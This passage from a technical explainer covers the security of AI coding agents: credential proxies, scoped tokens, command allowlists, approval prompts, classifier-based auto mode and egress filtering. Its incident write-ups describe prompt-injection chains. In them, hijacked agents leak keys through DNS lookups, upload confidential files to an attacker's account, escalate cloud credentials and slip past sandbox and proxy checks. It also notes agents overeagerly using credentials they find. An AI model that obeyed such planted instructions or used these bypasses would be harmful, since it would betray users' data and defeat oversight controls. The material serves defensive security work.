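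The proxy no longer enforces that restriction. Anthropic's current documentation, *Cloud environments*, says the proxy refuses to delete branches or push tags (labels that often mark releases), but doesn't limit which branches a push can update. Anthropic tells users to set that limit with GitHub's branch protection rules. GitHub is arguably a better place for the rule, since it then applies to every program that pushes to the repository. But somebody has to set it up, and a user who relies on the launch announcement may think the proxy still limits which branches can be updated.

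The proxy still refuses requests to GitHub's API for any repository the user hasn't attached to the session. It also blocks GraphQL, a query language that GitHub accepts at a single address, presumably because the address doesn't show which repository a query concerns.

Anthropic has extended the approach to other services. In July, cloud environments had no safe place to store secrets, and Anthropic told users not to put them in environment variables. Users can now add "network secrets", which a proxy attaches to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Adding one also lets the session contact the secret's service, even if the network settings would otherwise block it. Any command Claude runs can still read ordinary environment variables, and a GitHub token set there enters the sandbox unchanged.

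### What the agent can still do

The proxy can't distinguish a request the user wanted from one an attacker planted. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, because the proxy has the authority and a possibly hijacked agent chooses how to use it. If the proxy will attach a token that permits deleting a database, the agent can delete the database without seeing the token.

Even a permission that looks harmless can trigger actions with larger effects. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes a feature that lets Claude answer reviewers' comments on GitHub using the user's account. Some projects have automation that deploys software when a comment appears, so a reply from Claude could trigger a deployment. Anthropic advises checking for such automation before turning the feature on.

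The proxy can restrict requests by type as well as by destination. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a policy that lets an agent read from GitHub but refuses requests that would create, change or delete anything. The proxy enforces this policy, so those requests fail even if the token allows writing.

The service can add limits too. GitHub requires a human to review its Copilot cloud agent's work, and the person who asked for the changes can't approve them. By default, the project's automated jobs don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access has reviewed it and allowed them to run. This matters because those jobs may have secrets of their own.

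### Comparing two tokens

Some secrets have to be where the agent can read them, and any proxy might have a bug. Limiting what a token can do reduces the damage if someone steals it. Code Storage's *Ref policies* describes one way to do this for Git. Each task gets its own token, which lists the branches it may write to, such as those whose names begin with "agents/".

Suppose one developer gives an agent a personal token that never expires and can change every repository the developer works on. Another gives the agent a token for one repository and its "agents/" branches, which expires after an hour. A thief could do very different things with each:

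| | Personal token | Task token |
|---|---|---|
| Code the thief can read | Every repository the developer can open | One repository |
| Code the thief can change | Any unprotected branch in those repositories | Branches beginning with "agents/" |
| How long it works | Until someone cancels it | At most an hour |
| What the owner has to check afterwards | Every repository, since the theft | One set of branches, for one hour |

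The task token doesn't keep that repository's code confidential, and an hour is long enough for an automated attack. The expiry mainly helps when nobody notices a theft, because the token stops working without anyone having to act. Anthropic gives Cowork's virtual machine a similar token with reduced permissions for each session, and can cancel it without affecting the user's own login.

A token's permissions also depend on the identity behind it. Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions* distinguishes two kinds of token that the company's GitHub app uses. A user token can do only what both the user and the app have permission to do. An installation token has the permissions the app received when it was installed, across all the repositories in that installation. An agent that used an installation token while working for a junior employee might be able to change code that the employee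 couldn't.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers added an automated job that used Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user a shell.

The job's permissions were fairly narrow. It could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. However, it shared a cache (a store of files that jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. That nightly job had the publishing tokens, and an attacker who controlled the sorting job could plant files in the cache for it to run.

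The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (2026), published under the name adnanthekhan. He reported it on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach Cline, but got no answer until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it used to check showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had cancelled everything.

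On 17 February somebody used the npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines without their consent. The version was available for about eight hours. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Somebody with the same token could have published malware instead.

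The thief may have got the token through prompt injection. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he considers the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it. In tests on his own copy of the repository, Claude ran the planted code every time, which shows that the first step was practical.

The npm token was too broad because Cline published its nightly test versions and its ordinary versions as the same package, so a token meant for nightly versions could release software to everyone. Khan recommended a separate nightly package, with a token that worked only for that package. A thief could then have harmed only the people who had chosen the nightly version.

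The token also lasted too long. If someone stole it around the beginning of February, a token that expired within a few hours would have been useless by the 17th, whatever mistakes Cline made in cancelling it. Cline now has no long-lived npm tokens. Instead, its publishing job proves its identity through GitHub each time and receives temporary permission to publish.

This wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the publishing job, because the job can request a new token at any time. Datadog Security Labs found code in Shai-Hulud that requests a token this way and produces a valid certificate of origin for the infected package. So it matters just as much that Cline stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

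### Gemini CLI and Google Cloud

Google's Gemini CLI project also had an agent that sorted public issues, and Pillar Security twice found a way to turn its limited credentials into much stronger ones. Lisichkin (2026) describes the first case in *My Agentic Trust Issues*. The job's GitHub token expired when the job ended, and Google's developers had deliberately kept it out of the agent's environment variables. But an earlier step had saved a copy in the project's Git settings, where the agent could read it.

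The token couldn't change the code, but it could start other jobs. One of those jobs had write access and would run whatever version of the code the caller chose, so an attacker could have used the first token to get a second one with write access. Sorting issues didn't require permission to start jobs. Google disabled the job in April 2026 and changed Gemini CLI to enforce its list of permitted tools even when it approves commands automatically.

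The second case, from August, involved Google Cloud. In *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, Lisichkin (2026) found that the repaired job still used an old name for the setting that listed permitted tools. The current version of Gemini CLI ignored that name and allowed every command. An instruction planted in an issue could therefore make Gemini CLI run code that read a credentials file on the machine running the job.

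The credentials file held no permanent key. Google's system lets a GitHub job prove its identity and receive a temporary token for a service account, which is an account for a program. But Google's setup script had given this account the Token Creator role for the whole cloud project, so it could obtain tokens for every other service account there. One of those had Editor access, which would have let an attacker change most things in the project. Google changed the script to grant the role for only a single service account. It also corrected the tool restrictions and hid the credentials file from the agent.

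Lisichkin demonstrated both chains on copies of the jobs, with the agent's instructions relaxed so that it would reliably attempt the planted command. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence about the permissions but weak evidence about how often the original agents would have obeyed the command. But Pillar extracted real credentials from another Google repository that used the same kind of job, and reported this to Google immediately.

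Google says it used the cloud project in the August case only as a sandbox for sorting Gemini CLI issues, which would have limited the damage. But it had also recommended the setup script to other organisations for connecting Gemini CLI to Google Cloud. Correcting the script doesn't remove a role that an earlier version granted, so organisations that ran the old version should check their service accounts and remove the project-wide role.

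## Can approval prompts and command lists make the shell safe?

Google had listed the tools its Gemini CLI jobs could use, but the program failed to enforce the list in both attacks. Shell access is the broadest permission a coding agent has, because one command can read files, start other programs and use the network. This makes it hard to write a list of allowed shell commands, even if the program enforces it.

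Vendors screen each command by asking the user, comparing it with a list, or having another model evaluate it. All three methods depend on predicting what the command will do.

### Asking the user

In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of commands if that many were harmless.

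An experiment in the same announcement is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Still, the practice environment doesn't easily explain why refusals fell as sessions went on. Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but not enough, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

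Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting can work when an agent spends several minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little use against a command that sends a key to an attacker in under a second.

Many users also turn prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a language interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything the shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

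A sandbox removes the need for most prompts, because the harness can let a command run freely within fixed limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the operating-system sandbox was more convenient because it reduced prompts by 84 per cent, but this figure doesn't measure security.

Some prompts may still be worth keeping. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that some decisions depend on information only the user has. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't make clear whether the agent may delete branches that colleagues share, and a better model can't recover an intention the user never expressed. They found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a task, which shows that vendors find prompts useful but doesn't show that prompts prevent harm.

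Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may need more correction. Either way, people seem more willing to disagree about the direction of the work than about a single command. It makes sense to save prompts for actions that depend on the user's intentions and are hard to undo, such as publishing a package or changing a shared branch.

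### Why a command's name isn't enough

A denylist refuses the commands it names and permits the rest, while an allowlist permits only the commands it names. Claude Code uses both, along with a list of commands that require an approval prompt. It checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

Denylists fail because many different commands can do the same thing. Chen and Lin (2026, *One Goal, Many Commands*) collected 1,709 denylists for coding agents from GitHub. Their program, ShellSieve, used a language model to suggest commands that would do what each list was meant to prevent, then tested them in a sandbox. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists had gaps. One list blocked six programs that could display a file of secrets but missed ordinary copying and comparison programs that could also display it.

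Closing the gaps would have meant adding an average of 217 commands per list. ShellSieve inferred each list's purpose from the commands that list blocked, so some lists may already have done all their authors wanted. But the study considered only file operations and assumed that the harness applied every rule correctly, so it left out network access and bugs in the harness.

An allowlist avoids this problem but can still permit a harmful use of a familiar command. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) describes a case in Codex, which ran commands on its built-in safe list without approval and outside the sandbox. The list included a Git command that displays earlier changes but can also save its output to a file. An injected instruction could use that command to add a helper program to the project's Git settings, and Git would then run the attacker's code the next time the user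 compared versions.

The team that first checked the report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that the model might comply on another attempt, and that nothing else in Codex would then stop the command. OpenAI fixed the flaw in v0.95.0 in February 2026. According to the vulnerability database entry *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now checks the arguments of Git commands and any settings passed with them, and asks for approval unless the command is read-only.

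### Checking arguments and limiting effects

Checking a command's arguments is more precise than checking only its name, but the checker has to interpret the command the same way the shell and the program do. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the decisions of eight coding agents' checkers with what happened when Bash ran the same commands. One test had 55 cases in which programs normally used to inspect files instead changed files or started other programs. The policy was supposed to allow only reading, but every checker approved some of these cases, from nine for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code.

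Mistral Vibe had special checks for the arguments of 15 programs but still approved 20 of the 55 cases. A bug in a shared component also caused Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI to treat a second command as part of the first, so their deny rules never applied to the second. Li reported the flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and withheld the details needed to exploit the unpatched ones.

| What the control checks | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
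|---|---|---|
| The command's name | Ordinary uses of a program the user has ruled out | Another program with the same effect, or an unusual option |
| The parsed arguments | Known harmful options and file names | Options the checker misunderstands, and code the program loads |
| The effects, limited by the operating system | Access to forbidden files or connections | Harm within the permitted files and connections |

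Codex's read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. But when a user's allow rule matched a command, Codex ran that command without the sandbox, and 39 of the cases then made lasting changes. The February fix had corrected the check on Git commands, but in the November version an approval could still turn off the sandbox. An allow rule should remove the need to ask without expanding what the agent can access, two controls that a set of slides from UT Austin treats separately.

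Li also tested the attacks with language models running the agents. The prohibited effects occurred with every combination of eight agents and two models, although one agent was using a permissive default. Li mostly told the models directly to run the test commands, so the results show that the checks fail, but not how often a planted instruction would succeed.

Li's alternative, ShellPlan, interprets a command once and runs exactly that interpretation, without passing the text to a shell. For 20 common programs, it permits only listed options and arguments. It rejected all 4,174 attack cases in the main tests. An earlier version without these argument rules allowed 32 of the 55 misuse cases, so interpreting the command correctly wasn't enough.

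ShellPlan also rejects some useful commands. Six stronger models completed 56 of 60 harmless tasks with it and all 60 without it. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 with it and 33 without it. In one collection of recorded agent sessions, ShellPlan approved none of the 108 read-only steps because the agent began every command by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li designed both the defence and most of the attacks, so tests by other researchers would be useful.

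### An approved test command runs whatever is in the project

Suppose a developer lets an agent run the project's test command without asking. An injected instruction gets the agent to add a test that reads an access key, and the agent then runs the tests. The command has the same name and arguments the developer approved, but the project's code has changed. A malicious contributor could also add the test before the agent starts.

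ShellPlan has the same limitation. Li excludes test runners and npm from ShellPlan's main guarantee because they run code defined by the project. When Li's policy for recorded sessions allowed the Python test runner pytest, 44 of 398 approved commands had effects that the read-only policy prohibited, and all 44 were pytest runs. These weren't attacks, but they show that approving a test command doesn't limit what the tests do.

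Refusing to run tests would prevent this, but it would make a coding agent much less useful. Narrower rules help in some cases. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing a tool that launches other programs also allows whatever follows the tool's name, and recommends naming both the tool and the command it launches. But if that command runs the tests, it still executes whatever code they contain, so the sandbox has to limit that code while it runs.

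### Antigravity's search tool

Checks on shell commands can also miss programs started another way. Antigravity's file-search tool, described earlier, let an attacker run code despite Secure Mode. Lisichkin found that Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool and ran it before applying Secure Mode's restrictions on commands. The attack worked even when the user had turned off automatic execution.

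Antigravity neither checked the search text nor told the search program to treat it as a pattern rather than as options. Google fixed the flaw in February 2026, but any built-in tool that passes model-written text to another program needs both precautions.

### Asking another model

A model can consider the purpose of a command as well as its text. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

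Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the classifier works. Built-in tools for reading and searching skip it, as do edits inside the project, so it would not review a call that exploited a bug like Antigravity's in one of those search tools. For most other actions, a fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first blocked. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

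The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve something harmful, and tool output, which might contain an injection. A separate check looks for injections in that output and warns the agent about them. The classifier can examine a harmful script that the agent writes during the session, because the script is part of an action. But it doesn't receive the contents of a malicious test that was already in the project, so it may see only an ordinary request to run the tests.

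Auto mode also ignores users' broadest allow rules, such as those for Python, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Chen and Lin found that auto mode's list of these rules omitted a standard text-processing tool that can start a shell. They reported this to Anthropic, which acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

Anthropic has published several measurements of auto mode:

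| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands from the August experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | 7% missed, down from 12% |

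The first three results date from auto mode's launch and the last two from August. Overeager behaviour is when the agent, trying to help, does something the user hasn't authorised, such as using a credential it happened to find. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

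Auto mode did much better than the human testers, who missed 86 per cent of the same dangerous commands. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Auto mode is probably an improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

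The 0.4 and 17 per cent figures come from ordinary work, in which nobody was trying to deceive the classifier, so they don't measure resistance to a deliberate attacker. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. As with scanners, an attacker can practise against it in private and send the victim an attempt that worked. The tests with artificial attacks come closer to measuring that resistance, but they used a fixed set, so they can't show what a persistent attacker would eventually find.

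In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injection attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's own automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70 per cent. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. The test is less informative about what a reviewing model adds in Claude's auto mode, because attacks on Claude rarely succeeded even without it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate with permission checks bypassed was only 0.09 per cent. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model.

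The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts, testing three versions of an attack five times each. He says Anthropic replied that the classifier was a best-effort convenience, not a security guarantee. Fifteen trials are too few to establish a general success rate, but they show that a motivated attacker can succeed far more often than one would expect from the 17 per cent miss rate.

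### What command rules add to a sandbox

With a sandbox, most routine commands no longer need approval. In one of Claude Code's sandbox modes, commands run without a prompt if they stay within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic says a command that needs a new network domain still goes to the user, or to the classifier in auto mode. Deny rules still apply.

Those rules can prevent harm that the sandbox permits. A sandbox that lets an agent edit a project also lets it delete a week's work. If the agent is connected to GitHub, the sandbox may also permit a push to a shared branch. A deny rule or a prompt can stop the usual form of such a command. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the agent could run the same program in another form. The rule is therefore more useful against mistakes than against an attacker who knows it.

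Permission rules also cover the built-in tools that the command sandbox leaves out. The University of Vermont tells its staff to use deny rules for files that Claude should never touch, and notes that users can't override the ones an administrator sets.

Allow rules need the most care when they let a command run outside the sandbox. The developer should keep the list of such commands short and write out each one in full, including its arguments. Test and build commands don't belong on the list, because they would run the project's code with the user's full permissions.

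## How is outgoing traffic restricted, and how does data still get out?

Tests and builds often need the internet, usually to download libraries, but the same connection can bring an attacker's code into the sandbox or carry a developer's keys out of it. Restricting egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox, can stop the sandbox from fetching a payload, such as the command that 0DIN's script fetched through DNS. It can also prevent exfiltration, which means sending data to someone not entitled to it.

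Blocking uploads while allowing downloads wouldn't prevent exfiltration, because any web request can carry data out. For example, a program can put a password in the URL it requests.

### The route through a proxy

A default-deny design gives the sandbox no direct network access and permits chosen destinations through a proxy, an intermediary program that can refuse or alter traffic. Claude Code's command sandbox works this way. Anthropic's documentation explains what happens when, for example, a package manager tries to download a library:

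1. The package manager starts inside the sandbox, where it has no direct route to the internet.
2. Claude Code has set environment variables that direct programs to a proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The package manager asks this proxy to connect it to the registry, the public server that stores packages.
3. The proxy compares the registry's hostname with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty, and a list of denied ones.
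4. If the hostname is on neither list, the command normally waits while the user decides.
5. Once the hostname has passed, the proxy looks up its network address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. These include the user's own machine and an address from which programs on a cloud server can often get credentials.
6. Otherwise the proxy opens the connection and passes traffic in both directions. If it refuses, the package manager gets an error, and Claude sees which host the sandbox blocked.

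The fourth step depends on how the user has set up Claude Code. A user who approves a host can allow it for the current session or all later ones. In auto mode, a host that the classifier approves is open only to the command that needed it. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the proxy lets commands contact unlisted hosts, so someone who turns off the prompts because the sandbox is on may have no real network limit. A separate setting makes the proxy refuse every unlisted host in any mode, and anyone running the agent unattended should probably turn it on.

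The environment variables in the second step are only directions, and a malicious program can ignore them. The operating system has to make sure that ignoring them leads nowhere, and Linux and macOS do this differently:

| | Linux and WSL2 | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| What blocks a direct connection | A network namespace with no link to the real network | A Seatbelt rule that permits connections only to the proxy |
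| What happens if a program does its own DNS lookup | It gets an error | It gets an error |
| Whether a command can reach a server already running on the developer's machine | No, because each command has its own private local network | No, unless the user turns on a setting that opens every local port |

The Linux arrangement is harder to undo by accident. On macOS, a developer who wants the agent to test a local website may turn on the setting in the last row, which also exposes every other service listening on that machine to the agent. If one of those services accepts requests without a password, a hijacked agent can misuse it, as happened with Docker's service in Lisichkin's escapes.

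Claude Code's built-in web-fetching tool runs outside the command sandbox, so an administrator has to block a destination in both the sandbox and the permission rules.

### Sending a key in a DNS lookup

Programs usually look up a server's address before connecting to it. If the local DNS server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and record the queries. A program can therefore send out a secret by putting it in a name under the attacker's domain and looking that name up. The lookup alone delivers the secret, so a firewall that only blocks later connections doesn't prevent the leak.

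A single DNS lookup has room for an Amazon secret access key. The key has 40 characters, and the DNS standard allows up to 63 in each label, which is one of the parts of a name separated by dots. Some keys contain characters that don't survive a lookup unchanged, and encoding them makes the key longer. The encoded key still fits, because a full name can have several labels and about 250 characters.

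Claude Code's proxy avoids this leak by checking whether a hostname is allowed before looking it up, so no lookup for a blocked name leaves the machine. If a program tries to do its own lookup, it fails on both systems because the sandbox blocks the necessary traffic. On macOS, programs normally send lookups to a system service outside their sandbox, so anyone writing a Seatbelt profile should test lookups separately from ordinary connections.

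Docker's sandbox product had a DNS leak in 2026. It restricted web traffic to an allowlist, but its built-in DNS server forwarded every query to the host without checking the list, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039*. A hijacked agent could have used DNS queries to send data to a domain that wasn't on the allowlist. The remedy is to apply the allowlist to DNS lookups too, or to let only the proxy make them.

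The same channel existed in Claude Code in 2025, before it had a sandbox. Claude Code ran certain commands without asking for approval, including several that look up domain names to diagnose network problems. The researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* that an injected instruction could use these lookups to leak a key from a project file. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

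Encrypted DNS makes filtering harder for sandboxes that don't send everything through a proxy. DNS over TLS uses its own port, which OpenSandbox, an open-source sandbox, blocks by default, but DNS over HTTPS looks like ordinary encrypted web traffic. OpenSandbox can block DNS over HTTPS to a list of known servers, though the list won't cover servers its author doesn't know about. If the administrator turns on this option without supplying a list, OpenSandbox drops all traffic on the port that secure websites use. A default-deny proxy handles encrypted DNS better because it blocks every host that isn't on its allowlist, including unknown DNS servers.

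### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on private data without the program leaking it. The operating system can forbid obvious leaks, such as saving a copy of the data or sending it in a message. But the program may also have to produce something for its owner, such as a bill for the work, and it can hide data in the bill.

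Even a program with no output of that kind can communicate through its use of the machine. It might lock and unlock a file in a pattern that another program can detect, or alternate between heavy and light work so that other programs slow down at chosen moments. Lampson called these covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. Confining a program completely means finding every covert channel and controlling what the program puts into it. He expected this to take a lot of resources and suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage could limit each channel's capacity instead.

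Limiting a channel's capacity protects large amounts of data much better than it protects keys. A 40-character key in which each character is one of 64 possibilities contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits. A channel that carries one bit per second would take about 250 years to leak a gigabyte of source code or customer records, but only four minutes to leak the key, and coding agents often work for longer than that. A proxy can therefore make bulk theft impractical and still let a determined attacker get a key out, which is a good reason to keep the key out of the sandbox and use a credential-injecting proxy.

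In practice, attackers have had little need for covert channels. The two attacks that succeeded against Commey's ZTAC hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address, which is closer to Lampson's example of the bill than to a covert channel. Real products have also leaked whole files through permitted addresses.

### The Claude Cowork upload

Claude's apps can run code on a server, and in 2025 Anthropic let that code use the internet. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited it to a short list of domains. Willison recorded the list, which included GitHub, the package registries npm and PyPI, and the domain of Anthropic's API, through which other programs use Claude.

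Rehberger noticed that the API accepts file uploads from anyone with an Anthropic account. An attacker could plant an instruction containing their own account key, and Claude would upload the victim's data to the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a demonstration in which a user asked Claude to analyse a malicious document, and Claude sent the user's most recent chat to Rehberger's account. Each upload could contain up to 30 megabytes. Claude often refused the instruction, apparently because a visible account key looked suspicious, but Rehberger eventually found a wording that it accepted.

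Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as a model safety issue, which its security reporting programme didn't cover. Five days later it said this had been a mistake and such reports were in scope. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The same route was open when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. PromptArmor, a security company that monitors AI products for businesses, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after the release, on 14 January according to Willison (2026), whose piece has the same title. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property records, then uploaded a Word document that was supposed to be a skill for analysing them. The document contained an instruction in text too small and pale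 for a person to see. When the user asked for the analysis, Claude uploaded the largest file, which contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, to PromptArmor's account.

Cowork didn't ask the user to approve anything during the attack. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this attack. In a separate test, it also got Claude Opus 4.5, then a much stronger model, to upload customer records. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often either model would fail.

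Anthropic says the proxy checked the destination, identified it as Anthropic's own API and correctly let the traffic through. The theft worked because the proxy didn't check whose account would receive the data, not because of a flaw in the virtual machine. Anthropic couldn't simply remove the API from the list of allowed destinations, because Cowork can't run without it.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the API. It only passes requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine for the session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sandbox's behalf, which would have bypassed the network limits.

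The check has to happen near the agent because Anthropic's servers can't identify where a request started. An upload from a hijacked Cowork session with an attacker's key looks like any other customer's upload. However, an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system might be able to interfere with a proxy inside it. The fix blocks the demonstrated attack, but it probably relies on that operating system more than the outer network limits do.

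Rehberger had proposed essentially this fix about 11 weeks before PromptArmor's demonstration. The delay is hard to excuse, because Anthropic knew about the route when it released a product for people who weren't expected to understand shell commands.

### What an allowed domain permits

Anthropic concludes that an entry on an allowlist is a grant of capability, meaning permission to use every function that the domain offers. Its engineers had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. The new description is more accurate, and it makes the usual lists for coding agents look generous, because popular development services let strangers publish and receive files:

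| Allowed service | What an attacker could bring in | How an attacker could get data out |
|---|---|---|
| Code host, such as GitHub | Code or instructions from a public repository | A file or comment posted where the attacker can read it |
| Package registry, such as npm or PyPI | A malicious package | A package published under the attacker's account, with the data inside |
| File-storage service | Any file the attacker has stored | An upload to the attacker's storage |

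In each case the attacker can supply an account key in the injected instruction, as Rehberger and PromptArmor did. Hiding the developer's GitHub token from the sandbox stops the attacker from stealing it, but the agent can still use the attacker's token to upload the developer's source code.

Rehberger warned in October 2025 that other domains on Anthropic's default list might allow similar attacks. Docker gives the same warning about allowing all of github.com, which includes everything users have posted there. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* lists npm packages and gists (short files shared on GitHub) as ways to steal credentials. Formal sells a product for this problem and Docker sells sandboxes, but neither claim needs much proof because these services are designed to publish other people's files.

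Some entries permit more than they seem to. A hosting company may give each customer a subdomain, so a wildcard for the company's domain allows every customer's site, including an attacker's. In Claude Code, an entry without a port number allows every port on that host, so a rule written for a website may also permit connections to other services on the same host.

A program may also be able to reach a site that isn't on the list by using domain fronting. Claude Code's proxy and Docker's both allow or block connections by hostname and don't normally decrypt the traffic that follows. A program can therefore name an allowed site when it opens the connection and a different site inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same content delivery network, the network may forward the request to the second one. Several large networks now reject requests where the two names don't match, so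 the technique works in fewer places, but Anthropic and Docker both still list it as a limitation.

An allowlist still helps. Without one, an injected instruction can make the agent send data to any server, and the attacker needs no account with a company that might notice. An attacker who has to go through GitHub leaves the stolen files with a service that can remove them and close the account. But removal comes after the theft, and a log of allowed connections is unlikely to alert anyone because, as Anthropic notes, the theft is recorded as a successful, authorised request.

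### Two flaws in Claude Code's proxy

The Cowork proxy applied its rule correctly, but the security researcher Aonan Guan publicised two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. One stopped the sandbox from applying its rules at all, and the other let a program make it apply them to the wrong name.

The first flaw affected people who had chosen the strictest policy, an empty list of allowed domains, which was supposed to block all network access. The program checked whether the list contained any domains, and used the result to decide both whether it needed a proxy and whether to restrict the network. It therefore restricted the network only if the list contained at least one domain. Skipping the proxy for an empty list was reasonable, because the proxy would have had nothing to allow, but skipping the restriction left the network open.

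Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 November 2025, three days after another researcher, bendrucker, raised it on GitHub. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16 of its sandbox library and thanked bendrucker in the advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces. The sandbox now restricts the network whenever the user has set a network policy, and runs the proxy only if there is something to allow. Claude Code received the fix on 26 November, in version 2.0.55.

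The second flaw was that the proxy's filter and the operating system read the same hostname differently. Many programs treat the null byte, an invisible character, as the end of a piece of text. A hijacked command could request a hostname that began with the attacker's domain, continued with a null byte and ended with an allowed domain. The filter read the whole hostname and approved it because of its ending, but the operating system stopped at the null byte and connected to the attacker's domain. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* gives Guan's example of a policy that allowed only Google's subdomains.

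Li found the same kind of error in command checkers, and Commey found it in file rules. A filter should reject any hostname that contains invalid characters and pass on the exact name it approved, so that no later component has to interpret the original text again.

Guan and Anthropic disagree about when the second flaw was fixed, but on either account it lasted more than five months. Guan says it was present from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, until Claude Code 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team found the problem, published the fix in the library's code on 27 March and included it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan submitted his report on 3 April, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate.

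Guan mainly objects to how Anthropic disclosed the flaws. Anthropic assigned the first flaw's CVE to the library, whose name most Claude Code users wouldn't recognise, and didn't assign one to the second flaw. The release notes described the first fix as a correction to DNS handling and didn't mention the second flaw. Guan is right that this matters even after a quick repair. A team that had run agents with an empty list needed to know that the network had been open for five weeks, so it could check its logs and replace its keys.

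Users could have found the first flaw by having a sandboxed command try to contact an unlisted site. That test takes a minute and is worth repeating after an update. It wouldn't have revealed the second flaw, because the proxy correctly blocked ordinary unlisted names.

### Checking each request

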